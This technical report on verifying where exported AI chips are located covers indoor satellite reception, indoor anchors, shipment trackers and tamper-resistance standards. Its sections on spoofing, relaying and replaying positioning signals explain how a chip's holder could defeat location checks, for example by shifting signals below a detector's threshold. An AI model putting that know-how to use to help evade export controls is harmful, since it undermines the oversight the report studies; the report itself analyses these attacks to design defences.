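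With the extra 28 dB, a low-orbit signal in a thermally efficient building, where the median loss is 38 dB, would arrive at about −138.5 dBm instead of −166.5 dBm, strong enough for a moderately sensitive receiver. In the least favourable places, where the loss is 56 dB, it would still be too weak, at −156.5 dBm. These figures are only rough, because the satellites do not transmit at equal power and the signals differ in design. They suggest that a low-orbit signal could reach an antenna in many ordinary rooms, and perhaps one on top of a rack, but it may not reach a chip inside a closed metal case.

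Calculating a position from low-orbit satellites is harder because a receiver may have only one or two in view, too few to solve for three coordinates and a clock error at once. But each satellite crosses the sky in about ten minutes, so a stationary receiver can combine measurements from different moments, including the change in frequency as the satellite approaches and moves away. An ordinary quartz clock may drift by 0.6 microseconds in that time, equivalent to 180 metres, so the receiver must also estimate the drift or have a better clock. The resulting position is likely to be accurate to tens of metres, which is coarser than GPS outdoors but good enough for the 200-metre test.

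A position fix gives the location of the antenna that receives the signal. An antenna in the rack therefore gives a fix closer to the chip than a roof antenna can, which is the main attraction of the idea for chip verification. This advantage is lost if the signal turns out to need a roof antenna.

O'Gara and colleagues say STL could complement or replace timing checks over the internet, and think it could be most valuable for chips near the border of a restricted country. Whoever ran the scheme would have to pay for access to the satellite service. The paper leaves open whether satellite methods would be secure and cheap enough. Before writing the service into a rule, a verifier would want trials in working data halls, run by someone other than the seller, to answer that question.

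### Anchors in the building

The remaining remedy uses fixed radio devices, or anchors, at surveyed positions instead of satellites. A small tag on the server exchanges signals with them. Ultra-wideband tags time very short pulses. Radio travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so these tags can usually locate themselves to within tens of centimetres if nothing is in the way. Bluetooth systems commonly estimate distance from signal strength, which is cheaper and accurate to within a few metres. Radio-frequency identification (RFID), the technology in electronic passports, mostly shows that a tag is within range of a particular reader. Metal racks in a data hall block and reflect all of these signals, so an operator needs more anchors than in an open room.

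The accuracy is better than that of GPS, but only relative to the anchors. If the holder ships the racks and the anchors from Johor to Shenzhen and sets them up in the same arrangement, the distances between them will be unchanged, and the tags will calculate the same positions as before. To turn a position in the room into a position on Earth, the verifier has to know where the anchors are and trust that they have stayed there.

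IAPS rejects these short-range methods because someone would have to install equipment in each data centre beforehand. It would make an exception only if there were an agreement to use them universally and the devices had a more secure way to prove what they are. This objection is persuasive against a worldwide system, but the case for short-range methods is stronger at a single licensed site that an inspector visits anyway, since the inspector could survey and seal the anchors on the first visit. The tags could then show within hours that a server had left the room, which neither a repeater nor a shared roof antenna can do.

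A related idea needs no surveyed anchors. Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida and co-founder of the security company Caspia Technologies, described it in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Caspia's systems ping their neighbours, so if someone takes one away, the others can detect that it is gone. Tehranipoor accepts that this shows only that the systems are together, not where they are, and a thief would have to move the whole group to escape notice. That would seriously hinder an employee who steals eight chips, but not a smuggler who diverts a whole shipment of 10,000 before it reaches the licensed site, because those chips would still be together in China.

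Anchors and roof antennas therefore complement each other fairly well, since the antenna locates the building on Earth and the anchors locate each server within the building. Using them together still requires confirming that the antenna and the anchors are on the same site, which an inspection can do only for the day of the visit.

### Chips without power

Everything described so far requires the chip to be running. A chip in a shipping crate has no power to receive a signal, calculate its position or sign a report. This is a problem for export control because a diverted shipment may never reach the licensed data centre.

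A battery could power a receiver throughout a shipment if the receiver were switched on only briefly each day. The Garmin receiver draws 80 milliamps at 3.3 volts, or about 0.26 watts. Leaving it on for a 30-day journey would use 190 watt-hours, more than two typical laptop batteries hold, but switching it on for one minute a day would use 0.13 watt-hours over the whole journey, a small fraction of what an AA cell holds. Sending the result by mobile phone or satellite takes more energy, but freight companies already use battery-powered trackers that do this. Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that devices which constantly work out where they are need extra technology on the chip, drain batteries and require a great deal of software, but he was talking about real-time tracking, which a shipment doesn't need.

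Reception is the bigger problem, because a steel shipping container blocks satellite signals as effectively as a data hall does. A tracker inside may record a fix at the factory, nothing for three weeks, and then another when somebody opens the doors. A tracker on the outside of the crate gets more fixes but is easier to remove. In both cases the coordinates show where the tracker is, and the verifier has to assume that the chips are still in the crate.

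It may be more practical to accept the gap and limit its length. Under the requirements for Johor, any chip that has not appeared at the site within 30 days of export counts as missing. On arrival, each chip must authenticate itself as the one that left the factory. Infineon, a German chip maker, does something similar for other reasons. In 2020 it concluded that embedding location tracking, which would require final programming and testing in isolated secure rooms, would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. According to Erik Wood, its senior director of product security, Infineon chose instead to put a cryptographic key in each device at the factory. Customers can use the key to check on delivery that the part is genuine and that nobody has compromised it in transit.

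The extra $3 that deterred Infineon is more than the price of a $2 part but only 0.01% of the price of a $30,000 AI chip, so it is a weak argument against tracking AI chips. Infineon's alternative is still useful to a verifier, but it doesn't record the chip's route, since a chip could spend two weeks in a warehouse in another country and arrive with its key intact.

Storage causes a similar gap after installation. If the operator in Johor keeps 2 per cent of the chips as spares, 200 of them sit in a storeroom and report nothing. That is twice the number whose departure the verifier should detect within seven days. Old servers awaiting disposal add to the total. The operator could put every spare into a test machine once a week so that it can report, which takes staff time but needs no new technology. RFID tags and a reader at the storeroom door would be less work, since simple tags draw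 their power from the reader and need no battery. The reader only detects tags, so someone still has to open a few boxes from time to time to check that the chips are inside. How long a spare can go without reporting before the verifier asks about it is part of the wider problem of missing reports.

The table shows what each option measures and what the verifier must take on trust, besides the signal being genuine. The accuracy figures are rough and assume nobody interferes.

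| Option | Whose position it gives | Accuracy | Extra equipment | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver in the server | The receiver's antenna | Metres to tens of metres, if there is a fix | Receiver and antenna in each server | Enough signal reaches the rack |
| Roof antenna with cable | The roof antenna | A few metres | Antenna, amplifier, cables, splitters, receivers | The chips are at the other end of the cable |
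| Indoor repeater | The roof antenna | A few metres | Roof antenna, indoor transmitter, receivers | The chips are in the hall that the repeater serves |
| Low-orbit signal | The antenna that picks it up | Probably tens of metres | Special receiver, paid access | The signal reaches an antenna close to the chips |
| Indoor anchors | A tag, relative to the anchors | Tens of centimetres to a few metres; RFID shows presence only | Anchors or readers, and a tag on each server | The anchors are still where the inspector surveyed them |
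| Pings between neighbours | None; shows only that systems are together | Not applicable | Support in each system | Nobody has moved the whole group |
| Tracker on a crate | The tracker | A few metres in the open | Battery, receiver, transmitter | The chips are still in the crate |

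## Checking that the positioning signal is genuine

An antenna on the roof in Johor gives the receivers below it a strong signal and a position accurate to a few metres. A signal generator connected to the same cable could send them an equally strong signal that places them in any city its owner chose. The false position would look as precise as the real one, so the verifier needs some other way to tell them apart.

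### Why civilian signals are easy to imitate

Each GPS satellite's pulse pattern and data format are public, so any company can build a receiver without asking permission, and anyone can build a transmitter that imitates a satellite. The civilian signal contains nothing to authenticate it (Ranganathan, Ólafsdóttir and Capkun, 2016, *SPREE*). The transmitter needs little power because the real signals are faint at ground level. A normal receiver follows the strongest copy of each satellite's pattern and ignores weaker ones as noise.

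Jamming is the crudest form of interference. The attacker transmits noise that stops the receiver from getting a fix, and the verifier notices the failure. Spoofing supplies false signals in the right format. A spoofer can alter the data in the signals or shift their arrival times. Shifting the arrival times is enough to falsify the position, since a delay of a millionth of a second makes a satellite seem 300 metres further away.

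In a replay, the attacker passes on real signals, either immediately or later, and the receiver calculates the position of the antenna that first picked them up.

A verifier will have to deal with false signals even if every holder is honest. The European Commission (2025) says that spoofing causes position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without users realising, particularly around the Baltic, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East. An honest holder with a data centre in Gdansk, on the Baltic, could therefore report the wrong location because of somebody else's transmitter.

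### What the experiments showed

In 2011 Nils Tippenhauer and three colleagues worked out what a spoofer needs to take over a receiver that is already tracking the real satellites. Ranganathan and colleagues call this a seamless takeover and consider it one of the strongest known attacks. The false signals are synchronized with the real ones at first, so the receiver switches to them without losing the signal, and the position starts to drift only afterwards. Checking for a sudden loss of signal therefore will not detect the attack.

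University of Texas researchers steered a yacht off course in 2013 by sending it false positioning signals. A similar attack hijacked a drone with a spoofer that cost less than $1,000. In 2012, Nighswander and colleagues attacked the signal's data instead of its timing, and could make a receiver compute a satellite's position as the centre of the Earth. Several commercial receivers were vulnerable, and the attack permanently damaged some of them.

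The figure of about $200 for a spoofer comes from IAPS, which attributes it to a 2018 proof of concept by Zeng and colleagues. It is plausible but probably near the bottom of the price range. Ranganathan and colleagues mention a signal generator from 2015 that cost less than $300. Liu and Papadimitratos say in *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) that a suitable programmable radio costs at least hundreds of dollars and a high-quality simulator thousands.

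The difference hardly matters for AI chips, because even at $5,000 each, spoofers for 100 receivers in Johor would cost less than 0.2 per cent of the shipment's value. None of the experiments involved an AI chip, but if a chip maker used ordinary civilian receivers, they would have the same weaknesses.

### When the holder is the attacker

Most research on spoofing assumes that the user wants to know the receiver's true location, and that the attacker is some distance away and has to overpower the real signals without being noticed. A ship's captain, for example, will check the radar or the coastline if the receiver raises an alarm, and won't help the spoofer.

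The holder of a diverted chip, by contrast, wants to keep it from reporting its true location. There are precedents for users falsifying their own location. *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* (2021), a note from the European Union's space agency, EUSPA, says that the first widespread spoofing reported was by players of location-based games, who deceived their own phones. Liu and Papadimitratos describe "ghost drivers" who collect ride-sharing fares for trips they never made, and rental scooters that appear to be inside their permitted zone when they are far outside it.

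A holder has several advantages over an outsider:

- The holder controls the antenna and its cable, so the false signal never has to compete with a real one.
- The receiver can start up for the first time in its new location, which makes a seamless takeover unnecessary.
- A signal inside a cable or a metal room doesn't disturb the neighbours or attract the radio authorities.
- The holder can practise on a spare receiver until the result looks right.

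Each defence therefore has to pass two tests: whether it protects an honest data centre from a stranger's transmitter, and whether it still works when the data centre's operator is the one cheating. The first is worth something to a verifier even where the second fails, because it reduces false alerts. But export control depends mainly on the second. (A holder might also open the receiver or alter its output. Protecting the hardware is a separate problem, and the defences here deal only with the signal that reaches it.)

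### Looking for the real signal underneath

SPREE, the receiver that Ranganathan and colleagues built, looks for the genuine signal that remains when a stronger fake overpowers it. It assigns at least two tracking channels to each satellite, rather than the usual one, so that one can follow the strongest copy of the satellite's signal while another searches for weaker copies. It raises an alarm if two copies arrive too far apart in time. It also checks the satellites' data for sudden changes and for disagreements between satellites.

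"Too far apart" means more than 500 billionths of a second. SPREE can reliably separate copies with that spacing, and outdoor reflections are mostly less than 400 billionths late. A careful spoofer can therefore shift each satellite's signal by up to 500 billionths of a second without detection, which changes the measured distance by

3 × 10⁸ m/s × 5 × 10⁻⁷ s = 150 m

How far this moves the calculated position depends on where the satellites are. The researchers took 73 combinations of four satellites observed while driving more than 200 kilometres, and tried every possible set of shifts. The largest displacement for each combination averaged 455 metres. It was under a kilometre for most combinations but not all, although the paper's summary gives one kilometre as a firm limit. The exceptions involved satellites low in the sky, which a receiver can ignore. Having more than four satellites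 in view would restrict the attacker further.

SPREE, a receiver with one antenna, detected every attack in a public library of recorded spoofing signals. It raised no false alarms on the researchers' own outdoor recordings, which came from places that included a highway, a city with tall buildings and a dense forest. IAPS cites SPREE as an example of a spoofing-resistant receiver and says that such receivers typically need extra hardware, but SPREE's designers say that a software update to a modern receiver would be enough, which would take no extra space on the chip. *Spotr* (2020) criticizes SPREE for having difficulty telling a spoofer's signal from a reflection of a real one.

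SPREE would stop an outsider from making a chip in Johor appear to be in China, or the reverse. It wouldn't fully protect the 200-metre site test, because 455 metres is more than twice that distance.

A chip's holder can block the real signals, which defeats SPREE's central assumption that an attacker can hardly erase them. Ranganathan and colleagues base that assumption on the difficulty of cancelling the signals, which would require knowing the antenna's position to the centimetre and cancelling every reflection. But the walls of a data hall already keep most of the signal out, and the holder can remove the rest by disconnecting the roof antenna. SPREE would then find only the fake copy of each signal and detect no attack, and the false position could be anywhere on Earth.

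A legitimate repeater might set off SPREE's alarm. A hundred metres of cable delays the signal by about 400 billionths of a second, and 50 metres of air adds another 170. A server near a window could receive the direct signal and then a repeated copy about 570 billionths of a second later, just over SPREE's threshold.

### More antennas and other radio signals

Real satellite signals come from all over the sky, whereas those from a single spoofer come from one direction. A receiver with several antennas can measure the difference. Reflections make the measurement less reliable, and the antennas take up space, but a roof usually has room for them.

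Tippenhauer and colleagues proposed a related test that uses several synchronised receivers at known distances from one another. If the signals are genuine, two antennas 10 metres apart should give positions about 10 metres apart. If a single transmitter spoofs both, they give the same position, for the same reason that servers sharing an indoor repeater do. An attacker would need several transmitters to preserve the spacing, and each additional receiver reduces the number of places where those transmitters could be.

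That is a serious obstacle for an attacker outside the fence, but less of one for the holder, who can reach every antenna and supply each with its own signal. The test still forces the holder to use more equipment and keep it synchronised. It also rules out the cheapest setup for an honest holder, a shared roof antenna, so the verifier would have to require separate antennas and cables.

Another approach compares the satellite position with positions from Wi-Fi routers and mobile phone masts. Phones already combine these sources, but do little to check them against each other. When Liu and Papadimitratos spoofed the satellite signals to a phone running Google Maps, the app displayed a position close to the false one, even though the network-based position was different. They also showed that an attacker could jam the satellite signals and imitate Wi-Fi routers for less than $50.

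Their defence calculates many positions from different subsets of the available signals and checks whether they disagree. It detected attacks up to 62 per cent better than the methods they compared it with, which is a relative improvement, not the share of attacks it caught. It doesn't assume that any one source is trustworthy, but it assumes that the attacker can't remove all the genuine signals. That assumption is reasonable for a phone in a busy street. In a data hall, though, the chips' holder owns the Wi-Fi routers and the walls weaken signals from outside, so the holder could make all the sources agree on the wrong place.

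### Authenticating the satellites' data

Galileo has begun to change the signal itself, which none of these defences does. Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) lets a receiver check that the navigation data came from Galileo and that nobody has altered it. The service is free and available worldwide.

To let receivers check that its navigation data is genuine, Galileo uses a secret key to calculate a short code, called a tag, from the data. It broadcasts the data and the tag, and normally broadcasts the key 30 seconds later (Fernandez Hernandez, 2025). The receiver then uses the key to calculate the tag for itself. If the two tags match, the original must have come from Galileo, because only Galileo knew the key before its release. The chance of guessing a 40-bit tag, the minimum length, is about one in a trillion.

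The receiver also has to know that the key is genuine. The keys form a chain in which each new key, put through a public mathematical function, gives the previous one. The receiver can easily check a new key this way, but an attacker can't feasibly calculate the next one in advance. The chain starts from a root key, whose digital signature the receiver verifies with a public key. The receiver therefore stores no secret that a dishonest holder could steal.

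Once the key is public, anyone can make a matching tag. The receiver must therefore verify that the data and tag arrived before the key's release. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) require the receiver's clock to be within 30 seconds of Galileo time. A clock within 330 seconds is enough for a slower kind of tag, whose key is released five minutes later. If the clock meets neither limit, the receiver must not use OSNMA.

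Galileo's message authentication service, OSNMA, entered public testing in November 2021, and its initial service became operational on 24 July 2025, according to EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* web page. Liu and Papadimitratos noted in 2025 that the vast majority of receivers did not yet support authentication. Inside GNSS (2026) reported that by early 2026 the focus had shifted to getting manufacturers to adopt it. EUSPA's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) announced plans to authenticate more of Galileo's data, as well as GPS navigation data.

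OSNMA protects an honest data centre against a spoofer who invents navigation data. It also stops a dishonest holder with a simple signal generator, because the generator can't produce valid authentication tags. This protection works only if the verifier rejects fixes from unauthenticated signals. Otherwise the holder can leave out the authenticated signals and blame poor reception.

OSNMA can also conflict with indoor reception. According to EUSPA's 2021 note, a receiver that fetches navigation data over a network, as some high-sensitivity models do, can't use OSNMA directly because the data to be checked doesn't come from the broadcast. The operator of the network service would have to check it instead. For a chip verifier, this is another reason to use a roof antenna.

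The bigger limitation is that OSNMA authenticates the signal's data but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) says the service cannot by itself guarantee an authentic position. That also depends on the receiver, and the EU doesn't currently plan to certify receivers, so a chip regulator would have to arrange its own tests.

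### Authenticating the ranges

Chimera, the planned GPS equivalent, is designed to let receivers check the ranging signal as well as the data. It would hide secret marks in the pulse pattern that the receiver uses to measure distance, then reveal their positions afterwards. A spoofer who didn't know the positions in advance would leave the marks out or put them in the wrong places.

Galileo has similar plans. One future service will authenticate both signals and data from its second-generation satellites, while another will use an encrypted signal that the current satellites transmit. Once these services are running, a spoofer will find it much harder to shift one satellite's signal relative to the others.

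Military signals already have this protection, because their pulse patterns are secret. Nobody without the key can generate them, so they are a strong defence against outsiders. But a receiver needs the key too, so a chip maker would have to put a secret military key in chips sold to the buyers the verifier suspects. Governments are unlikely to agree to this. Galileo restricts its encrypted government service to authorised users, and IAPS says that encrypted GPS is reserved for the military.

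### Why a genuine signal can give a false position

If the 10,000 chips have left Johor but the roof antenna is still there, the holder can send everything the antenna picks up to the chips' new location. Like an indoor repeater, the relay delays every satellite's signal equally, so a receiver at the new location treats the delay as clock error and calculates a position in Johor.

Replayed signals pass every authentication check because the data, the tags and any secret marks are real, and the signals still have the right timing relative to one another. Authentication shows who made the signal but can't show where the receiver was when it arrived. Ranganathan and colleagues make the same point about cryptographic protection in general, and IAPS warns that even encrypted military signals may be open to replay, depending on how they work.

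OSNMA's clock requirement catches an old recording if the receiver has the correct time. A week-old recording would be 604,800 seconds late, and the tolerance is 30 seconds. But the requirement doesn't catch a live relay, which adds a delay of only thousandths of a second. It was designed to stop attackers from using a key after its release, not to detect relays. *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated replay attacks that satisfied the requirement, some in real time and some not.

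### What a trusted clock can detect

The relay does leave one trace, which is that the signal arrives late. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so 1,000 kilometres of fibre adds

1,000 km ÷ 200,000 km/s = 0.005 s, or 5 milliseconds

The receiver sets its time from the signal, so it will be 5 milliseconds slow. It can't detect this from the satellite signals, because they are all consistent with one another. It needs a second clock that has never been corrected using the relayed signal and that the holder can't adjust.

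Even a good clock drifts. A frequency error of one part in 100 million adds up to about 0.9 milliseconds a day (86,400 seconds × 10⁻⁸), so after six days the clock could be wrong by as much as the relay's delay.

The useful period is only half as long in practice, because the clock may run fast or slow. If it could be wrong by *d* milliseconds, the verifier has to tolerate an apparent delay of *d* to avoid accusing honest holders. A relayed signal that is 5 milliseconds late may appear only 5 − *d* milliseconds late. The verifier can therefore be certain of detecting it only if 5 − *d* is greater than *d*, so *d* must be less than 2.5 milliseconds.

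| Clock's frequency error | Possible drift per day | Time for which it can reliably reveal a 5-millisecond delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 100,000 (watch crystal) | 864 milliseconds | 4 minutes |
| 1 part in 10 million | 8.6 milliseconds | 7 hours |
| 1 part in 100 million | 0.86 milliseconds | 2.9 days |
| 1 part in 1 billion | 0.086 milliseconds | 29 days |

Ranganathan and colleagues put the error of modern temperature-compensated crystals at between one part in 10 million and one part in a billion, and their price at under $10. These clocks still need correcting at intervals ranging from hours to weeks. A watch crystal, by contrast, would satisfy OSNMA's 30-second requirement for about a month, so a receiver can comply fully with OSNMA and still have a clock far too inaccurate to expose a relay.

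Detecting a relay depends as much on its distance as on the clock, and longer relays are easier to detect. Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Johor, so a fibre relay between them would add a delay of at least 10 milliseconds. The delay from Gdansk to Kaliningrad is only half a millisecond, which a clock with an error of one part in 100 million could reliably reveal for seven hours. If the holder moved the chips 5 kilometres across town, the same clock would be useful for about 20 minutes. This test can help show that a chip is not in a distant country, but it does very little to confirm that the chip is at its claimed site.

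A careful verifier would also assume a faster relay. Radio travels at the full speed of light, which reduces the delay over 1,000 kilometres from 5 to 3.3 milliseconds. Liu and Papadimitratos mention attacks that make replayed signals seem to arrive earlier than they do.

Checking the signal's time against a clock doesn't work without authentication either. Someone who generates open GPS signals can give them any time, including the correct one, so no delay appears. Authentication limits this by making the attacker wait for data that nobody can predict. OSNMA only partly does this, because its pulse patterns are public and some of its data is predictable. The planned services that authenticate the ranges should make the delay harder to hide.

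### Where the trusted time comes from

The second clock needs a time source other than the satellites, because correcting it from their signals would make it copy the relay's delay. GPS World considers a receiver that temporarily can't trust the network or incoming signals and must rely on its own oscillator. A chip in a shipping crate is in that situation for weeks. After 30 days, a clock with an error of one part in 100 million could be 26 milliseconds out, even if its battery lasted. An inspector could set the clock on the installation visit, but returning to Johor every three days to reset it would be impractical.

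The remaining option is a time server on the internet. The server can sign its messages so that the holder can't alter them, but the holder can still delay them. The receiver can determine only that the server wrote its reply sometime between the request leaving and the reply arriving. If the round trip takes *T* milliseconds and the receiver assumes the midpoint, its clock may be wrong by up to *T*/2. By the same reasoning as before, the clock can reveal a 5-millisecond relay with certainty only if *T* is less than 5 milliseconds.

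But a signal in fibre can travel at most 500 kilometres and back in 5 milliseconds. If the server also checks the chip's signature and times the exchange itself, a reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 500 kilometres. This delay-based location check meets the first requirement for Johor, that the chips are not in a destination of concern, without any satellite signal. The satellite fix could still add the building's address, but the time check might not detect a relay from that building to somewhere else within the 500 kilometres.

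## Protecting the receiver and tying it to the chip

Even if the receiver in Johor picks up genuine satellite signals at the right time and calculates the right position, the verifier knows only where the antenna is. To conclude anything about the chips, the verifier also needs binding, the assurance that the receiver is in the same place as the chip named in the report. The holder could separate the two devices, because it has both of them, a private building and plenty of time.

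### What a signature proves

In a typical design, the verifier sends the chip a random number as a challenge. The receiver passes its latest location fix to the chip, which uses a private key stored inside it to sign the fix and the challenge together. The verifier checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer recorded at the factory. Because the challenge is different each time, the holder can't reuse an old report.

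A valid signature proves that something with the right private key signed this message after the verifier sent the challenge, but not that the receiver, the key and the working chip were in one place. The holder could leave the receiver in Johor and send its fixes over the internet to chips in China, which would sign them as usual. If the key is in a separate security processor beside the AI chip, the holder could leave that processor behind and take the chip. The holder might also extract the key and put it in a decoy. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call protecting the private key the main security issue for chips that attest to their own location, because whoever extracts it can fake the location.

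Giving the receiver its own key lets the verifier identify which receiver made the fix and check that nobody altered it on the way to the chip, but the receiver could still be an ocean away from the chip.

To limit that distance, the chip could time the receiver's answer. If the answer comes back within 100 billionths of a second, the receiver is at most 15 metres away, since light covers 30 metres in that time and the message has to go both ways. The chip's clock doesn't have to be accurate, because a holder who halved its speed would only stretch the limit to 30 metres. The connection would have to be fast and dedicated, though, because every extra millisecond allowed for the answer adds 150 kilometres to the limit. Calculating a signature takes too long, so the receiver would have to send a short unpredictable answer first and sign it afterwards.

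Some proposals use the word "binding" for a different connection. *V-GAP* (2026), an IETF Internet-Draft (a proposal, not an adopted standard), would tie the identity of software to the identity of the chip it runs on and to a verified physical location. This would not tie a receiver to the chip. *V-GAP* would also let the software prove that it is inside a permitted zone without disclosing its coordinates, which could make location checks more acceptable to data-centre operators.

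### Where to put the receiver

A designer can put the receiver on the chip, on the chip's circuit board, elsewhere in the server, or in the shipping packaging. The costs below are rough estimates for parts.

| Placement | Cost | Space | Ease of removal | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the chip | Expensive redesign, then little per chip | Very scarce | Very hard without damaging the chip | Strong for the receiver, but not for its antenna |
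| On the board | Perhaps $10–50 per chip | Tight | A skilled technician can unsolder it | Moderate; strong if the chip times its answers |
| In the server | Perhaps $50–200 per server | Usually available | A few screws and a cable | Weak, because technicians can take the chips out |
| In the packaging | Perhaps $20–200 per crate | Plenty | Anyone who unpacks the crate can do it | None after delivery |

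Putting the receiver on the chip gives less protection than it seems to, because the antenna has to go outside the chip, where the holder can disconnect it without touching the receiver. A simple GPS antenna is about a quarter of a wavelength long, or nearly 5 centimetres, whereas a large piece of AI silicon is about 3 centimetres across. Compact ceramic antennas exist, but they also have to go outside the chip. In a metal rack, the antenna probably has to be outside the server as well.

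A board-level receiver is more practical because a manufacturer can add it without redesigning the chip. The factory could record which receiver belongs with which chip, and the chip could reject location fixes from any other receiver. A technician might still move the receiver and reconnect it with a longer link, so the timed answer still matters. When an honest operator replaces a faulty receiver, somebody has to authorise the new pair, and a dishonest operator could request the same authorisation.

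AI servers commonly hold eight chips, so 10,000 chips in Johor would fill 1,250 servers. At $100 per receiver, putting one in each server would cost $125,000, or $12.50 a chip. If each receiver had its own antenna, this would also meet the requirement that no single false signal can change the reported position of more than 100 chips. But operators routinely take chips out of servers for repair, so a server whose receiver reports every day could hold no chips. Every chip therefore has to answer its own challenge.

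### Trackers hidden in shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. They did so to build cases against smugglers, and only in selected shipments under investigation, according to Fortune (2025). These reports are the best public evidence of what happens to a tracker when the people handling the goods want to get rid of it.

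The Citizen's reprint of a Reuters report, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, describes a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. Another of its sources had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers. Two China-based resellers of restricted chips said they regularly inspected diverted shipments for trackers.

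Most of this comes from unnamed people, but a court affidavit supports part of it. The case is against two Chinese nationals whom US prosecutors accused of illegally shipping chips worth tens of millions of dollars. According to the affidavit, one conspirator sent another a message telling them to check servers containing Nvidia's H200 chips for a tracker: "You must look for it carefully."

Smugglers therefore look for trackers and sometimes find them, even inside servers. It is unknown how often they miss one, because smugglers have no pictures of trackers they didn't find, and Reuters could not establish how often the authorities used the devices. Putting several trackers in one shipment makes it harder to find them all, since someone who finds a large one on the box may stop looking.

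A compulsory receiver would lose the advantage of secrecy, because its position would be in the service manual and every holder would know to look for it. But the verifier would expect regular reports from it, and would at least notice if removal stopped them. The investigators' trackers are also separate from anything the manufacturer builds in. Nvidia told Reuters, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," according to The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025).

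### Four kinds of interference

ISO/IEC (2015), a technical specification on physical security, distinguishes defences that resist tampering, leave evidence of it, detect it, or respond to it. A hard casing resists tampering, and a seal leaves evidence that helps only if somebody inspects the seal. A sensor can detect tampering and raise an alarm, and a responding device can also erase its keys. The table matches these defences to what a holder might do.

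| Interference | Main defences | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the receiver | Numbered seals, hard casing, regular challenges | Removal that the holder passes off as a fault |
| Separating the receiver from the chip | Timed answers between them, movement sensors | Moving both together |
| Interfering with the inputs | Voltage and temperature sensors, inspection of antenna cables | A false signal of normal strength |
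| Extracting the key | Enclosure that erases the key, fingerprinting of the chip | An attack that the sensors do not detect |

Seals are cheap but take time to check. At two minutes each, an inspector would need about 42 hours to examine all 1,250 servers in Johor. The inspector also has to compare each seal's number with a record, because a holder who breaks a seal may replace it with one that looks the same.

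A movement sensor can show that a server has left its rack, but it is poor at showing where the server went. It measures acceleration, and the receiver would have to add up those measurements to get speed and then distance. If the sensor has a constant error of a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the calculated position after *t* seconds is wrong by

½ × 0.0098 m/s² × t²

After an hour, that is more than 60 kilometres. The sensor can therefore serve as an alarm, but it is nearly useless as a substitute for GPS. It also needs a battery when the server is unplugged, and it will respond even to a legitimate move to the next row.

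Regular challenges are the only defence in the table that works from a distance and costs almost nothing to repeat. They confirm that a device with the key still responds, but the responses will continue as before if the holder has moved all the hardware together or extracted the key.

### What the FIPS 140-3 levels claim

A regulator who wants better protection than a seal can use FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which are devices or programs that store and use keys. The standard has four levels, and independent laboratories test products against them, according to NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide for designers who use one of the company's chips, summarises the physical requirements.

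| Level | Physical protection | What it is meant to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts with a standard protective coating | No special defence against tampering |
| 2 | Tamper-evident features and an opaque covering | Interference leaves traces, and nobody can simply look inside |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, identifiable seals, resistance to probing through openings, and immediate erasure of unprotected secrets if someone tampers with a cover or door | Opening the device the obvious way destroys its secrets |
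| 4 | Detection and response around the whole enclosure, with protection against deliberately induced faults | Cutting through a wall should trigger the response too |

Levels 3 and 4 also cover extreme conditions, such as an abnormal voltage or temperature, which an attacker may use to make a device misbehave. At level 3 the manufacturer can either build in protection or test the device rigorously, but at level 4 it must build in protection.

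For location reports, level 2 is useful only if inspectors visit, because a broken seal does not alert US officials remotely. NIST says the levels are meant to suit environments ranging from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. The guards at the Johor data centre work for the holder, so for the verifier the site is closer to an unprotected location. This is an argument for at least level 3, and preferably level 4.

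Even level 4 wouldn't bind the receiver to the AI chip, because the standard protects what is inside a defined boundary, mainly keys and other secrets. A level 4 module could sign location fixes from a receiver hundreds of kilometres away. Somebody could also drive the module, intact and fully compliant, to another country. A rule that cited FIPS 140-3 would therefore have to require the receiver and the chip to be inside the same boundary, or specify how the chip measures the distance between them.

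The boundary also affects who is responsible. AMD leaves coatings and enclosures to the manufacturer that builds its chip into a product. Similarly, an AI chip maker might obtain a certificate for the part that stores the key while another company designs the server around it. A regulator would need to know which parts the laboratory had tested.

NIST warns that conformance does not ensure that a module is secure. It says the aim of security design is to make an attack cost more than the possible payoff. The payoff from attacking a bank's key module is whatever the keys protect, while for Johor it is the use of chips worth $300 million, or more if buyers in China would pay a premium. An enclosure that costs $1 million to defeat may therefore be inadequate if one successful method works on the whole shipment.

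The rule would also need to say which edition of the standard applies. NIST based FIPS 140-3 on the 2012 edition of an international standard. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) has since replaced that edition, and its requirements are reworded and partly new.

### When the holder can reach the key

James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's public documents place the attestation key for its AI chips directly on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Removing it would take highly specialised tools, though the magazine adds that this might not deter a motivated attacker. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) mentions focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as possible tools.

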